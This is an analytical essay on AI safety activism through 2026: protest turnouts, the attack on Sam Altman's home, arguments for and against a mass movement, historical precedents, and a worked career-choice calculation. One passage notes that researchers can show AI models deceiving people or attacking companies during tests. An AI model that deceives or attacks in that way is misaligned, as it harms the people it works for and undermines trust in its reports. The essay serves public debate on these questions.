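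The table shows the largest protests of 2026 for which there are estimates of attendance.

| Month | City | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | about 300 at its peak | Chief executives should publicly support a pause |
| March | San Francisco | between a few dozen and about 200 | Each company should promise to pause if the others do |
| July | San Francisco | about 350 | An end to the race for superintelligence, with many also worried about jobs |
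| November | San Francisco | about 150 | A treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence |
| November | Paris | about 100 | A treaty between states to stop the race |
| November | London | hundreds | A pause and tighter regulation |

According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the February march was the biggest AI protest Britain had seen and several times the size of one the previous summer. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. The July figure comes from *San Francisco*, a report published by rf-news, a small German site. The report calls the July protest the largest against AI in American history. A coalition of at least six groups organised it.

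La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that November's protests spread to about 20 cities on one Saturday. The crowd in San Francisco, however, was less than half the size of July's. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* puts attendance at London's march that month in the hundreds. These protests followed the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of September, when a worried public had more reason than ever to turn out.

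The San Francisco protesters had timed their demand around a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Five days later, Trump told the leaders of other Pacific countries that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). A few hundred people could hardly have expected anything else, because they were asking two presidents for one of the hardest concessions they could make and had no obvious way to make either of them worse off for refusing.

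Protests are small partly because of who the movement's members are. Elmore has said that people who really understand the issue tend not to like protesting. Some AI safety videos now reach millions of viewers, but their makers often ask viewers to do nothing more political than subscribe to a newsletter.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, his backpack reportedly contained a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI. Within two days police also arrested two people over shots fired at the house, but they reportedly had no connection to him.

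Over the previous two years the man had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. The organisation said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in the AI safety community also quickly condemned the attack. Many strangers on social media joked about it and were delighted, much as some had been in 2024 after a gunman killed the head of a health insurance company.

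An earlier alarm came in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat. Stop AI said that one of its senior members had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced him and warned the police and the AI companies.

The 2022 experiments suggest that violence by a fringe might make PauseAI look more reasonable by comparison. But participants in those experiments read about two separate groups, and a newspaper reader who learns that the suspect used PauseAI's chat server may not see two groups. Nobody has published a survey comparing opinions of AI safety organisations just before and just after the attack, and any later comparison would mostly reflect the events of the summer. Whatever its effect on public support, the attack gave the companies a legitimate reason to treat protesters as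 a security problem.

Some people concluded that campaigners should stop telling the public that AI might kill everyone. Transformer argues that climate campaigners have described a catastrophe for decades without a wave of attacks on oil executives, and that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. That is plausible, though few climate campaigners claim that everyone alive could be dead within a few years.

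### The case against building a movement

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025 by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, makes the fullest case against a mass movement. Leicht thinks AI safety has two assets, the public's genuine support for regulation and the credibility of its experts, and argues that organisers would put both at risk.

He expects a movement to drift from its aims. Most people who want AI regulated are not thinking about extinction, so organisers would have to recruit them through jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies, and those causes could then take over. Movements also find it hard to change their demands, because members see a change as a betrayal, yet the right demands on AI keep changing. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, would later have been asking for something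 unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but AI campaigners have no similar way to measure a fall in the risk of extinction.

Under public pressure, even a sympathetic politician might do the wrong thing. If the public demands only "AI regulation", a legislator can satisfy it with a rule that does nothing about dangerous models.

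Leicht also worries about how donor-funded pressure would look. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI. He credits opposition from the populist right, which senators took to be spontaneous. He thinks senators could have dismissed the phone calls if they had been able to trace them to groups funded by AI safety donors. He accepts that radicals sometimes help moderates, but only if people can clearly tell the two apart, and in AI safety both may depend on the same few funders.

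Others fear polarisation. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US used to work on environmental policy and watched climate change become a partisan issue in America. He told Transformer that he wants to avoid this with AI "at all costs", so his group tries to appeal to both parties. The 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll suggests that AI may already be becoming a partisan issue. Democrats campaigned against data centres in 2026, and people who opposed them were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after researchers allowed for party and ideology.

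Leicht would rather see many narrow groups, each speaking for people with a particular interest. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Artists could campaign on copyright and unions on jobs. Each group would have a demand its members understood, and none could embarrass the whole field. But a copyright law does not address the risk of an AI escaping human control. Leicht's plan depends on these groups also supporting safety bills when their support is needed, and it is unclear why they would.

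### The case for a broad coalition

Supporters of a movement reply that the quiet approach has already been tried and has failed. Most of the big AI companies fought California's SB 1047, even though it was a fairly mild bill. Some advocates conclude that moderation earns no goodwill from the industry and that they should try to change what politicians regard as reasonable. However, the weaker SB 53 did later pass.

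Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that the AI safety cause can never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with other constituencies. He expects Congress to pass some AI legislation eventually, and thinks the groups that take part will shape it. He also thinks the people AI is already hurting will fight hardest. They include graduates who can't find work and women whose faces appear in fake pornography. Few of these people are in the AI safety community.

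John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs a nonprofit that warns about extinction, wants campaigners to court worried parents and neighbours of data centres, saying "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". His record illustrates Leicht's fear of association. The Center for AI Safety parted with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. He said he regretted the language.

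Transformer answers the objection that other causes would push extinction aside by saying that extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns. A cause in that position may have to join a coalition to get onto the agenda at all. This reply is strong if the alternative is public pressure from safety campaigners alone, who have not yet drawn enough people to fill a large hall. It is weaker against Leicht, whose alternative was expert lobbying backed by unorganised public support.

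Events since September 2025 partly support Leicht's argument. Data centres were the issue that brought out voters, who were mostly worried about water, noise and bills. Minh Nguyen, who moved from climate activism to AI safety, had cited data centres' water use as an issue where safety researchers and other critics of AI could not agree even on the facts. But the groups devoted to loss of control have not drifted from that concern. In March, Stop the AI Race asked for a conditional pause by companies, and in November it asked for an international treaty. A small movement can therefore change its demand quickly without giving up its aim, though one with a million members might not be able to.

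Attempts to join the two constituencies are at an early stage. In Pittsburgh, a student effective altruism group has formed a coalition with campus Democrats and two unions of about 1,000 members each, and it wants a treaty with China. De Simone says PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. This condition protects the group's message from capture but may also keep the group small, because someone angry about electricity prices has no particular reason to want a pause.

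The Congress elected in November 2026 will test these arguments. Anger about data centres may have helped Democrats win control of it, which gives them a reason to legislate. They could satisfy those voters with rules on water and electricity prices and leave the training of dangerous models unregulated. Safety advocates who want more will have to get a specific demand into the same bill and persuade the people who voted against data centres to care whether it stays there.

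## How far do the historical lessons apply to AI safety researchers?

Most people who argue about AI strategy can find a precedent that suits them. A researcher who takes a job at an AI company can cite the Fabians, who got their ideas into government by working with politicians. One who refuses such a job can cite the Quakers, who gave up trading in slaves before they asked Parliament to ban the trade. Neither precedent shows what would happen if AI safety researchers used the same strategy.

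### What case histories can prove

Successful movements leave more records than unsuccessful ones. Their members write memoirs, their institutions keep archives, and historians study how they succeeded. The Fellowship of the New Life came out of the same meetings as the Fabian Society, and people probably remember it mainly because of the Fabians. Other Victorian societies with equally good pamphlets may have left almost no records.

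Reading only the histories of successful movements makes it easy to mistake a common habit for a cause of success. Suppose nine in ten small movements are patient, and patience makes no difference to whether they succeed. Nine in ten successful movements will then be patient too. The Fabians, the free-market economists and the conservative lawyers all worked for decades before they got much of what they wanted. To learn whether patience helped them, we would need to know how many equally patient movements got nothing.

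It is also hard to say what would have happened without a movement. Kolb points out in *Protest and Opportunities* that interest groups, public opinion, the media and political parties all influence the same decisions. The Townsend Movement, which *The Outcomes of Social Movements* uses as an example, began in 1934 and demanded $200 a month for every American aged sixty or over. It never won this, but it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935, which created a national pension scheme. One historian could call the movement a failure, and another could say it helped to win pensions for millions within two years. A third could say it made little difference, because President Roosevelt's officials were already working on pensions.

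People can also choose a comparison because it supports what they already plan to do. Harris (2021), in *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology*, gives the example of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that relied on mass civil disobedience. Its co-founder Roger Hallam claimed in 2019 that successful episodes of civil resistance last three to six months, and its handbook cited the suffragettes, the American civil rights movement and the Indian independence movement. After three years of intermittent protest, the group had arguably achieved one of its three goals. Harris suggests that the precedents misled it because those earlier campaigners were demanding rights for themselves, while environmentalists act largely on behalf of others.

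The Sentience Institute, where Jamie Harris works, studies how movements get society to care about new groups, such as farmed animals. It compares two movements before applying lessons from one to the other, looking at features such as whether a movement's members are the people it is meant to help, how much money it has, how recent it is, and whether it wants something unprecedented or wants to keep things as they are. It then looks for patterns that recur in several movements, since a tactic that worked once may have depended on local circumstances.

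AI safety researchers do not fit neatly into this list. If they are right about the danger, they are trying to save themselves, as the suffragettes were trying to win the vote for themselves. But they are also trying to save everyone else, including the executives they oppose, and most people have never asked for their help.

### Looking for patterns in many movements

Harris (2021), in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, compared the institute's five completed case studies with several by other researchers. He concluded that social change is more likely if credible professional groups call for it before a movement seeks mass participation. The AI safety community has mostly followed this order, but Harris could not say when a movement should go from one stage to the next.

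Two of his other findings suggest what kind of demand might succeed. Companies give up a product more readily when it brings in little of their profit, and campaigners against slavery and the death penalty won their first laws in places where the practice was not in regular use. Frontier AI is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they will probably resist any demand to stop selling it. But nobody yet earns money from superintelligence, so a ban on it should be easier to win now than after somebody has built it, though investors already value these companies partly for what the companies hope to build.

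These findings are weak evidence, as Harris acknowledges. He scored each movement on 43 measures, which makes 903 possible pairs. If none of the measures were related, about 45 pairs would still pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. He did not test every pair, and he left out some correlations that he thought misleading, which was reasonable but gave his own judgement more influence over the results. He also drew on a study of environmentalism by Animal Charity Evaluators. The organisation's *Social Movement Analysis* says it has discontinued its series on social movements because the series no longer represents the quality of its current research.

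Even judgements about which movements succeeded can go out of date. In June 2021 Harris counted the American anti-abortion movement among the less successful ones. A year later the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion.

Researchers can learn more by comparing groups that want similar things in different places. In *What Works?*, Fuller (2005) describes a study of American organisations that campaigned for homeless people. Some succeeded through disruptive protest in cities where they had allies on the council, while others succeeded without disruption in cities that already had an agency for homelessness. Where a group had both council allies and an agency, its tactics made no difference. A similar study of AI companies might find that protests achieve something at one company and only annoy sympathetic managers at another.

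### Gamson's random sample

The sociologist William Gamson partly corrected for the habit of studying only famous successes. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he randomly sampled 53 of the hundreds of groups that had challenged powerful opponents in the United States between 1800 and 1945. Fuller reports that 49% of the sampled groups won most or all of the new advantages they wanted. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 35% and 62%.

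Gamson also asked whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for. He counted this acceptance as a form of success even if the group won none of its policy goals (Goldstone 2004). The table shows how acceptance and policy gains were related.

| | Won new advantages | Did not win them |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accepted the group | 20 groups | 5 groups |
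| Opponents did not accept it | 6 groups | 22 groups |

Of the 25 groups that won acceptance, five won nothing else, and Gamson described those five as co-opted. This is some evidence against the fear that the powerful usually accept critics instead of making concessions to them. But the other 20 might have won both acceptance and concessions because they were strong, in which case a weak group that won acceptance could not expect concessions too.

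Groups that wanted to replace their opponents rarely succeeded. For example, early labour organisations that wanted workers to take over companies failed, while some that asked employers for concessions did better. Shutting down OpenAI would be more like replacing an opponent, while letting outside evaluators in would be a concession by the company. Gamson also found that groups that split into factions did worse. But Fuller cites other research in which a movement benefited from having several organisations with different tactics, so people in AI safety don't all have to agree. Holly Elmore and the safety staff she criticises may do each other little harm as long as they don't have to run an organisation together.

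Gamson's sample still excludes groups that left no record, and all the groups in it were American. Most of them could also survive a defeat. A union that lost a strike in 1890 could try again in 1900, but AI safety researchers may not get a second attempt.

### How the AI case differs

The table compares AI safety researchers with three of the historical groups.

| | Fabians | Quakers against slavery | Atomic scientists | AI safety researchers |
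|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Decades, with no deadline | More than a century, at great cost to enslaved people | A few years | Under ten years, many of them expect |
| Money | Little at first, then a bequest | Members' own wealth | Government funds | Large sums from a few donors, and high pay at AI companies |
| Could others replace them? | Yes, but they were not withholding their work | Yes, other traders could | Individuals yes, a large group perhaps not | Disputed |
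| Dependence on the powerful | Low | Low once they left office | High | High for employees and evaluators, lower for campaigners |
| Did elites have an interest in agreeing? | Often, to win votes | Slave traders and planters did not | In building the bomb, but rarely in restraint | Mixed, since they want both profit and survival |
| Did spreading the idea speed up the danger? | No | No | Probably, in 1939 | Probably, in the early years |

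The short time available changes the Fabian lesson most. The Fabian Society took 34 years to get from its first meeting to Labour's 1918 constitution, and the free-market economists waited about as long for a government to adopt their ideas. A programme like that, started today, would take too long for somebody who expects a catastrophe within ten years.

But the AI safety community started in about 2000, and it has already spent a generation training researchers and trying to convince professors. It can use those people now, despite the deadline. The deadline mainly rules out new projects that would take decades, such as founding a university. Even these may keep some value, because nobody knows when the deadline is. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of catastrophe within 15 years should still value a project that produces results only after 15 years at about 40% of what it would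 otherwise be worth.

Time also limits what researchers can learn from the Quakers. Thirty-one years passed between the Philadelphia Quakers' decision to expel slaveholders and Parliament's ban on the slave trade. AI researchers who refuse jobs may gain credibility as the Quakers did, but they would have much less time to use it.

AI safety researchers may be harder to replace than slave traders were, so if many of them refused to work with a company, they could slow it directly. But they also depend more on the companies they would be refusing. A Quaker merchant could leave the slave trade and sell something else, while an evaluator who breaks with a developer loses access to its models and can no longer do the job.

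More money helps with a short deadline, because a large donor can pay for a new organisation within months. But it can also leave leaders accountable to few people. According to Marshall Ganz, whose work on California's farm workers Fuller summarises, leaders make better decisions when they are accountable to members, and they are more accountable when members supply some of the resources. Fabian members, for example, had to approve each pamphlet. Most AI safety organisations have no comparable membership, and if one major donor makes a mistake, many of them may repeat it.

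AI safety researchers have one advantage that the Quakers lacked. The catastrophe they describe would kill AI executives along with everyone else, while slave traders were in no danger of becoming slaves. An executive who believes the researchers therefore has a selfish reason to hold back, as in Katja Grace's arms-race games.

However, the campaigners against slavery had better evidence than AI safety researchers have. Thomas Clarkson could go to the ports and collect proof of what was happening on the ships. AI safety researchers can show that models deceive people or attack companies during tests, but they can't document the extinction they warn about, because it hasn't happened.

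The last row of the table matters most for anyone who wants to warn governments, because a warning can add to the danger. Leo Szilard helped to start a bomb programme by warning that a bomb was possible, and early AI safety advocates may have done something similar. The Fabians did not run this risk when they told ministers about hungry schoolchildren. The risk is now smaller with companies, because by 2026 they all know that AI is valuable, but it may still be large with governments that have not yet decided whether to treat AI as a weapon.

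### Does the community provoke resistance by seeking power?

People outside the AI safety community might resist it because they fear its influence, whatever they think of its arguments. In 2024 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that the community is unusually prone to **structural power-seeking**, his term for actions that increase a group's power, regardless of its motives. It raises large sums and seeks influence in governments and companies. It prefers to hire and fund people who share its worries, recruits students, and tries to stop some research and models from becoming public. Ngo did not accuse its members of selfishness, and he accepted that nobody gets much done without some power.

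He attributed the resistance to outsiders' inability to check motives. A selfish group and a selfless one might both claim to need influence in order to save the world, so an outsider may pay little attention to the claim and look at who would end up in charge. His examples of backlash included critics' objections when companies did not release their models, journalists' portrayals of AI safety as a kind of conspiracy, and the formation of an opposing movement for faster, openly published AI. He expected these struggles to get harder as AI became more valuable and drew in people who are extremely good at winning power.

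Ngo advised the community to concentrate on informing the public and on preventing anyone from gaining too much control over AI. He also thought it should care less about whether officials already feared AI and more about whether they were competent. In a later addition, he warned against feeling responsible for making sure that everything goes well. He argued that people who feel this way will try to control anyone who might spoil their plan, and will try to take even more control when that provokes resistance.

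One reader proposed that the community instead become better at winning power struggles, admitting that this would be uncooperative but thinking it worth doing to some degree. Some successful movements behaved this way. The Fabians, for example, gave a newspaper an invented speech. But the AI safety community relies on people believing its warnings about something they cannot see for themselves, so it would lose a great deal if caught in such a trick. It could still learn to count votes, draft bills and build alliances without deceiving anyone.

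Another reader asked whether Ngo was sure that the Fabians and the Mont Pelerin Society had been any less power-seeking than the AI safety community. Ngo replied that he had compared the community with most other advocacy groups, not all of them. Nobody has measured the difference. The Fabians did many of the things on his list, including recruiting able young people and placing them in public office. They seem to have provoked less resistance than he would predict, perhaps because they had little money and many voters wanted the same reforms.

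Several readers pointed out that Ngo's own employer was seeking far more power than any safety group. One said that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was an attempt to stop companies like OpenAI from gaining power. Ngo added a note about his job. His possible bias is a reason to look for other explanations of the backlash, though it does not make his argument wrong.

Another explanation is that people resist the cost of a movement's demands. Another participant argued that environmentalists were bound to meet resistance because they made polluters pay for damage that had previously cost them nothing. This explanation probably fits the political fund Leading the Future better than Ngo's theory does. Its backers would have reason to oppose an expensive safety law even if a group with no money or influence had proposed it. Ngo's theory better explains critics with no profits to protect,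 such as AI ethics researchers who ask whose values the machines will follow.

### Did the community underestimate its own power?

In 2026 Ngo published a retrospective that seems at first to make the opposite complaint. He argued that the AI safety community had made serious strategic mistakes, and one reader took him to mean that people had acted wrongly because they underestimated their own power. Ngo thought the community was repeating some of these mistakes by trusting Anthropic too much, as it had once trusted OpenAI, by doing safety research that closely resembled work to make AI more capable, and by trying to get the US government to take advanced AI much more seriously.

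Ngo's two complaints are consistent if the community was good at gaining positions but bad at using them. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopted different rules about when they would slow down or stop. The community had friends, former colleagues or donors connected with all three. It could have insisted that they agree on one rule, let outsiders run the tests, and promise to pause together.

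A commentator who made this suggestion in July 2026 was unsure that it would have worked. He thought safety advocates had won only two of the main political struggles at OpenAI. In one, OpenAI's nonprofit kept a special right to intervene on safety when the company restructured in 2025. But that took pressure from former employees, Nobel laureates, campaign groups and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the advocates could not count on so much help every time. An agreement between three companies would also soon have needed more members, because in July 2024 a model that Meta gave away was only one point behind Anthropic's best on an index of AI capabilities.

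When OpenAI's directors tried to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, they overestimated how much power their legal right to remove him gave them. Two of the directors had links to effective altruism, so the attempt is further evidence against the idea that the community underestimated its power.

Whether worried employees should use their power or try to gain more depends partly on how many there are. The commentator imagined a company where they needed half of the staff to win a dispute. If they made up 5%, he thought, they should concentrate on recruiting. If they were close to half, they could sign a pledge that took effect only when enough colleagues had joined. Such a pledge could also show them how strong they were, and nobody would have to risk going first if the organisers kept the names secret until it took effect. The 1,300 employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for much less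 than a halt, so their signatures do not show how many would refuse to work.

He also defended the effort to alert the US government. Safety advocates have few allies at companies such as xAI, and a law may be one of the few ways to restrain those companies. Ngo's warning is stronger if the government is likely to start a military programme than if it is likely to regulate. Advocates can reduce the risk by asking for a specific law instead of only telling officials how powerful AI will be.

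### The job offer again

These arguments can lead to different answers for the same person. Suppose a frontier developer offers a safety job to a researcher whose best alternative is to set up an independent institute to evaluate AI models. The numbers here are illustrative, but they show which assumptions her decision depends on.

Her work at the company will do 10 points of good a year if the company listens to her and none if it doesn't. Either way, some of her work will help the company move faster, which does 2 points of harm a year. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the company will listen, so the job is worth 6 minus 2, or 4 points a year. But if she refuses the job, a replacement will do 20% of the same good and harm, so her own contribution is the other 80%, or 3.2 points a year.

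The institute would take three years to set up and would then do 5 points of good a year. Nobody else would create it. She expects that in four years it will be too late for either choice to matter.

| Assumptions | Value of the job | Value of the institute |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 12.8 | 5 |
| A replacement would do 80% of the same work | 3.2 | 5 |
| She has twelve years instead of four | 38.4 | 45 |
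| The chance that the company listens is 10% | −3.2 | 5 |

On the original assumptions, she should take the job. If only one assumption changes, the institute becomes the better choice if a replacement would do more than about 69% of her work, if she has more than about eight years, or if the chance that the company listens is below about 36%.

The value of taking the job depends on who would otherwise fill it. In the table, the replacement is assumed to do the same share of the good as of the harm. A replacement who cared less about safety might do all of the harm and only 20% of the good. Refusing would then prevent no harm, and the job would be worth 19.2 points instead of 12.8. If the replacement were just as worried and capable, the researcher would lose almost nothing by going elsewhere.

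A short deadline favours the job only because the institute takes three years to set up. If she could do 5 points of good a year outside the company from the first day, that would be better than the job however much time was left. She might find such a position at an existing evaluator like METR, but METR could also hire somebody else, so she would have to subtract the good that person would have done there too.

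Whether the company would listen is the hardest of the three to judge from outside, because it has every reason to seem attentive while it is trying to hire her. She could take the job, find out within a year and leave if it ignored her. With twelve years available, this plan is worth about 61 points, compared with 38 for taking the job and staying whatever happens. The 61 points combine 3.2 for the first year, a 60% chance of 70.4 from eleven more years at a company that listens, and a 40% chance of 40 from starting the institute a year late. With four years available, the plan is worth about 15 points, not much more than staying, because she would leave too late to build the institute.

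The plan works only if she really would leave. The example of officials who stayed in government during the Vietnam War suggests that leaving is hard, and a few years of high pay and friendly colleagues might also change what she counts as being ignored.

Researchers could test for this with a method Doug McAdam used to study Freedom Summer, a 1964 project that took northern volunteers to Mississippi to help Black residents register to vote. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* describes how he found the original applications and, twenty years later, compared those who had gone with accepted applicants who had stayed at home. Those who went were more radical just after that summer, and the difference lasted for decades. Surveys of AI company staff before and after hiring would be more informative if they also followed researchers who had turned down the same jobs.

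Nobody has published such a study, so for now she has to ask people who have worked there. The most useful answer would be an example of a release that the company delayed or changed because someone in that job objected. If none of them can think of one, she should probably put the chance that the company will listen to her well below 60%.
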